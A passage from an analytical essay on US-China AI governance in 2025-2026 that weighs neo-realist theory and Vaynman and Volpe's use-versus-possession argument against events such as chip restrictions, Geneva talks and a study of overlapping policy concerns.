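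Neo-realists can point to the chip restrictions, which continued while the leaders talked about guardrails. They would also expect the country that is behind to accept limits more willingly, and China speaks more favorably of rules. But Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi on "globally applicable rules and standards", which might not limit what China may build.

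Vaynman and Volpe came closest to forecasting these events. In 2023 they suggested that states would regulate how AI is used, because inspecting who has it would reveal too much. The Geneva talks and the understanding on military decisions fit this theory, since both are about use. The theory explains Kratsios's speeches less well, because nobody had asked him to admit inspectors when he rejected global governance.

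More agreement may be possible than these decisions suggest. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries and finds considerable overlap, for instance in concerns about the reliability and transparency of AI systems. Those subjects are easier to agree on than a ceiling on capabilities. Neither government has publicly offered the other a verified ceiling, so the events of these two years do not show whether either would have rejected one out of pride, concern about relative gains or fear for its secrets.
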